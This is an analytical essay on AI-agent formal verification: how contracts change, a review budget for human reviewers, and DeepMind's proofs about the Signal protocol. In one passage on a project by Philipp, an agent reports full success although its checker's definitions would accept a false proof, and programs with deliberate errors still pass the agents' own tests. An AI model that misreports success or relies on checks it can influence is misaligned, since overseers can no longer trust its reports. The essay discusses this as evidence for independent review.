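The third step would be impractical if people had to read every intermediate specification. In the xv6 project, the specifications of individual functions fill about 85,000 lines, but the theorem about what a user sees on the screen depends on only 4,627 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines. If an agent weakens an internal function's specification, the proofs of the functions that call it may fail, but the checker won't accept the final theorem without a valid proof. People therefore need to review changes to the final theorem, the definitions it uses and the processor model. Rocq can list those definitions.

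For the fourth step, here is what the owner might write about four possible changes to the original transfer contract.

| Change | Newly allowed | Newly forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Add the 32-bit limit as a precondition | Any behaviour when the payee's balance would exceed the limit | Nothing |
| Require only that the total stays the same | Doing nothing, or moving the wrong amount | Nothing |
| Cover transfers the payer can't afford, and require that they change nothing | Nothing | Any other response to such a transfer |
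| Charge the payer a fee of 1 cent, and assume there is enough money for it | Charging the fee, and any behaviour when customers send their whole balance | Charging no fee, as the current program does |

The last row is likely to surprise people, because the old contract covered a customer who sends everything in the account and the new one doesn't. Such a transfer leaves no money for the fee. Whoever writes the statement has to notice this and decide whether the bank should refuse the transfer.

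A verifier can help check the statement. Let *P* and *Q* be the old precondition and postcondition, and *P*′ and *Q*′ the new ones. A change allows no new programs if *P* implies *P*′ and if, whenever *P* holds, *Q*′ implies *Q*. Any program that meets the new contract then also meets the old one. Swapping the old and new conditions tests whether the change forbids anything. The 32-bit limit fails the first test because a transfer of 1 cent from a payer with 1 cent to a payee with 4,294,967,295 cents satisfies *P* but not *P*′.

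This check is useful because people easily confuse the two directions. Weakening a precondition makes the proof harder, because the program must then handle more inputs, so an agent looking for an easier proof would strengthen it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* mistakenly warns that an agent might weaken a precondition to make a difficult proof succeed.

When the owner repeats the earlier tests, some results should change. With balances of 100 and 50 cents and a payment of 30, the old contract accepted 70 and 80, but the contract with the fee should reject them and accept 69 and 80. If the plain statement doesn't explain a changed result, the owner should reject the change until someone can explain that result.

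### How often specifications change

Few studies measure how often people change specifications after verifying the code. The studies of seL4 that *QED at Large* (2020) surveys deal mainly with effort and the size of specifications, code and proofs.

Human experts, too, often change specifications to make proofs easier. Klein's team counted the changes they made while writing the proofs. The first stage, which linked the main specification to a more detailed one, led to about 300 changes in the main specification and 200 in the detailed one. About half corrected bugs, and the rest made verification more convenient. Connecting the detailed specification to the C code led to another 78 changes to the specifications, of which 44 made the proof easier and 34 stated limits of the program that users ought to know about.

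There is less evidence about finished software. The developers of HACL\* found errors in specifications twice in nine years, but that count excludes changes in requirements. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that their 26 kernel updates changed 118,420 lines of written specification and proof, but they don't give separate figures for each. Projects that keep specifications in their own files could use their version histories to count changes to them.

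## How much human work remains and whether people can keep pace

A bank that finds a mistake in one contract can correct it and leave the proofs to its agents. Whether people could do the same for all the software they rely on depends on how much they have to write or read and how fast they can do it. Google DeepMind's verification of code from the messaging service Signal, which the company announced on 10 November 2026, is a good case to measure.

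### What DeepMind proved about Signal

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. The proofs cover two parts of its protocol. In PQXDH, the opening handshake, two people agree on a secret, even if one of them is offline at the time. In the Triple Ratchet, their phones keep replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. The theorems cover four properties:

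- Handshake secrecy means that nobody else learns the secret the two people agree on.
- Authentication means that a message really comes from the person it seems to come from.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes private again after a temporary break-in.

The last of these doesn't help while an attacker still has access to the phone's secrets, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out.

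Chaudhuri and colleagues proved their theorems about compiled machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. They don't have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust their own description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors. Microsoft's proofs for SymCrypt are about the Rust source code, so they apply to the compiled program only if the compiler translates that code correctly.

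The team needed a complete program to examine, so it linked libsignal to a small command-line program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The proofs therefore don't cover all of libsignal, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains, and they leave out key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an eavesdropper could work them out and read the messages, and all the theorems would still be true. The proofs also don't cover the rest of the app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the example of an app with extra code that copies a user's messages.

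The team also wrote contracts for low-level cryptographic components, such as encryption functions, but assumed rather than proved that the code meets them. Its symbolic proofs assume that encryption can't be broken without the right key and that the attacker can do anything else with the messages. Its computational proofs cover any attacking program that runs on an ordinary computer with limited computing power, and they limit the program's chance of success. The team's only result against a future quantum computer is a symbolic proof of the handshake's secrecy.

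To test the specifications, the team put two old bugs back into copies of Signal's code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version broke one of the symbolic security theorems. These proofs are better evidence than failed proof attempts would be, and they show that these theorems aren't vacuous. But this mutation test used only two bugs, both already understood, and it didn't cover the computational theorems. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the current code, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

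### Who did the work

People set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others. Agents then wrote the Lean definitions of AArch64, including what each processor instruction does, how memory behaves and how a program calls the Linux operating system. Next, researchers and models together turned Signal's security goals into formal statements. Human experts reviewed every statement, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

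Agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model then wrote the proofs on their own. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the machine code. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The web page description for Google's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million lines". The difference hardly affects the human work, since nobody has to read the proofs.

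The verification took four weeks. The paper has nine authors, and if all of them had worked on it full time, they would have spent 36 person-weeks, or about eight months of one person's time. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things, other people may have helped, and someone had to develop the agents first.

DeepMind acknowledges that its analysis was also faster because of Signal's earlier verification work, according to UA.News. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of SPQR, a newer part of Signal's code. The proofs run automatically whenever the code changes, and Signal's engineers maintain them as part of their normal work. A team that starts with code nobody has worked on verifying will probably need longer.

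Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as writing that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". This agrees with Lahiri's view that validating specifications is the central bottleneck. However, most of the effort can still be a small amount of work. The original seL4 specification took about four person-months, less than 2% of 20 person-years. If agents had written the proofs, those same four person-months would have been nearly all of the human effort. The researchers' statement is therefore compatible with the views of Kleppmann and de Moura, who both expect specifications to be easier than the work AI takes over.

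The researchers also write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They found that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature". Writing the specification therefore took more than copying published documentation, even for a famous protocol.

### Two figures for what people had to check

Accounts of the project give two figures that are easy to confuse: 26,000 trusted lines, and 1% of "the codebase" flagged for human review.

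The security specifications and the description of AArch64 are part of the trusted base. Together they total 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs.

The 1% figure comes from an audit by agents. ETV Bharat reports that agents reviewed the proof and flagged areas that a person needed to recheck, while Lean checked the rest automatically. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents flagged these areas while writing the proofs about machine code. Neither outlet defines "codebase". One percent of the whole Lean development would be about 65,000 lines, two and a half times the number of trusted lines, but the figure could be much smaller if the term means Signal's own code.

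The first figure is the better basis for planning human review because it counts what has to be right, while the second depends on agents' judgement of what a person should look at. An audit by agents can usefully add to what people read, but it is not a safe reason to skip anything in the trusted base.

Philipp illustrates why with a project in which agents built programs that check the answers of automated solvers. For one program, the agent reported full success even though the definitions would have let a false proof through. Another program passed its tests, but so did three versions with deliberate errors that made them unsafe. A third passed the verifier but could still print the wrong verdict. In every case the agent's own checks had passed, and Philipp concludes that only checks the agents can't influence count as evidence.

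### A review budget

If *k* reviewers each read all *L* trusted lines at *v* lines an hour, the review takes *kL*/*v* person-hours. The right value of *v* for formal specifications is unknown, so the table assumes a wide range of speeds for the 26,000 lines.

| Lines an hour | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,040 hours | 2,080 hours | 3,120 hours |
| 100 | 260 hours | 520 hours | 780 hours |
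| 400 | 65 hours | 130 hours | 195 hours |

Nine people working 40 hours a week for four weeks have 1,440 hours in total. Two reviewers would use about a third of that if they read 100 lines an hour, and more than all of it at 25 lines an hour. One person reading the 6.5 million lines of proof at 100 lines an hour would need 65,000 hours, or about 36 years, so the proof checker saves far more time than faster reading could.

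If people also had to read 65,000 flagged lines, one reviewer would need another 650 hours at the middle speed of 100 lines an hour, so it matters what the 1% refers to.

A second reviewer doubles the reviewing work but helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study missed 51% of the incorrect postconditions. If three such readers missed errors independently, all three would miss the same one only 13% of the time. But some errors are much harder to notice. Only one in ten programmers noticed the fault in the postcondition about numbers that two lists have in common, so three readers would all miss it about 73% of the time. For errors like that, running the specification on a known case is a better use of an hour than a third reading.

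The budget covers only one careful reading. People also have to find out what is wanted beforehand and reread whatever changes after their first objections, and they may have to steer the agents. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), researchers didn't have to recheck any proofs, but they guided the design of the definitions and redirected agents whose proofs were too specialised to be useful elsewhere.

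### The same budget for a large firm

Signal's core is small, critical software that changes slowly and protects many people, whereas a large firm produces new code every day. For illustration, suppose a firm accepts a million lines of AI-written code a week. Suppose also that each specification is a sixth as long as its program, as in the SymCrypt project, that two people read every line, and that each reader can read closely for 20 hours a week.

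| Lines an hour | Reviewers needed to read the specifications | Reviewers needed to read the code instead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 667 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 167 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 42 | 250 |

A firm with thousands of engineers could employ 167 reviewers if it could find that many people who read formal specifications well, but Brooker and Desai's account of AWS suggests that they would be hard to find.

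The saving is sixfold at every speed, because it comes only from the specifications being shorter than the code. Growth in the amount of code can cancel this saving. If the amount of code doubled every year, then after a little more than two and a half years the firm would need 1,000 people to read specifications, as many as it would have needed to read the code at the start.

The ratio of one to six could be too high or too low. SymCrypt's specifications follow published standards, and the count leaves out the theorems about each public function. Business rules may take more lines to state than a cipher. But a faster version of an old program needs no new specification, and many programs can share a specification.

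### How cheap proofs change the arithmetic

Before agents could write proofs, the proofs were the part that became hard to manage as projects grew. Matichuk and others (2015) studied seL4 and other large projects and found that proof size grew with the square of the statement's size. Suppose that reviewing a statement takes one hour and proving it takes 50, and that the effort of proving is proportional to the size of the proof. A statement ten times as long would then take 10 hours to review and 5,000 to prove. People who had to do both had a strong reason to keep their specifications short and leave things out.

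When agents take over the 5,000 hours of work, human work grows only in proportion to the specification, so people can specify more of what they want. Chaudhuri and colleagues could aim for guarantees from the protocol down to machine code partly because no human had to write the 5.3 million lines in between.

The proofs themselves still grow quickly. The engine in *SafeJIT* (2026) is a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program is running. Its C code grew by about half, from 4,400 lines to about 6,500, while the Lean code grew to two and a half times its original length, from 194,000 lines to about 485,000. The later Lean total covers two kinds of processor (221,000 lines for one and 264,000 for the other), so it isn't a precise measure of growth. The fastest growth came with speed optimisations to the engine.

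Proofs cost money even if nobody reads them. Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying SymCrypt's algorithms from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust, though the cost varies widely between algorithms and models. At $3 a line, their 16,680 lines would cost about $50,000, which is little for software that runs on so many computers. The large firm's million lines a week would cost $3 million a week, so money might limit how much ordinary software a firm verifies before reviewers' time does. DeepMind has not disclosed what the Signal project cost.

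*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a cheaper result. Its system verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in recorded model fees. People supplied the contracts for the functions that other programs call, along with a library of trusted definitions and arithmetic facts. The system wrote all the internal specifications and proofs without changing the program. As in the xv6 project, nobody has to approve those internal specifications one by one. But the 11.4 hours don't include the time people spent on the contracts and trusted library.

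The effort of reading a specification may also grow faster than its length, because clauses can conflict with each other. The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, from 45 pairs for 10 clauses to 4,950 for 100. Tools can search for outright contradictions, but they can't recognise when two sensible clauses together produce behaviour nobody wanted.

### Specifications that no person approves

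If human approval limits how fast a firm can work, the firm can speed up by dropping it. The case for doing so is strongest for requirements everyone agrees on, such as that a program shouldn't crash or read memory it has already freed.

The OSS-Verify system in *Pre-QED* (2026) starts from a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random data to a library to try to make it fail. The harness serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. For every input smaller than 64 MB, agents prove that the harness finishes normally, with no memory errors and no failed checks, whatever the modelled operating system does. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq, which need essentially no human review.

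This approach could keep up with almost any amount of code, as long as harnesses are available and someone pays for the proofs. But it covers only the calls that the harness makes, and another program may use the library differently. So far, it also handles only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors.

A harness can contain more ambitious checks, such as compressing and decompressing data and comparing the result with the original, and the proof then covers those checks too. These checks still reflect human intent, because whoever wrote the harness chose them. But they may have chosen them for testing, without expecting them to become the complete definition of correct behaviour. As with the Lean version of zlib, a library that compressed nothing could pass a round-trip check.

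Specula, a system from July 2026, generates specifications for system code autonomously. With such a system, the reviewers in the table above would have nothing left to read. Specifications like these can still be useful without human approval, because they give an agent something definite to test the code against. When the code and the specification disagree, an engineer can investigate the disagreement without having read the rest of the specification.

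When a model infers a specification from code, the two can agree and still be wrong, because the code is the model's only evidence of what people want. For example, a model that read the bank's program, which pays twice when a phone resends a request, could reasonably specify that every request moves money. The program would meet that specification and the proof would be valid, but customers would keep paying twice. Someone from the bank might have objected if asked to approve the specification. A second model could also object, but it would need other evidence of what the bank wants, such as a written policy or customer complaints.

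June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, have warned about AI-written specifications. In *SWE-PROOF*, AI auditors rejected an average of 44% of the draft specifications, which is good reason for caution. DeepMind's models helped write the specifications for Signal, but people still had to approve them.

A firm could require proofs against crashes and memory errors in all its code, which would give people no new specifications to read. People would then approve full specifications only for the code where a mistake would do the most damage. If that code were a tenth of the million lines, the firm would need about 17 reviewers at 100 lines an hour, instead of 167. Someone would have to choose the tenth, and the refund rules, permissions and prices in the rest could still be wrong.
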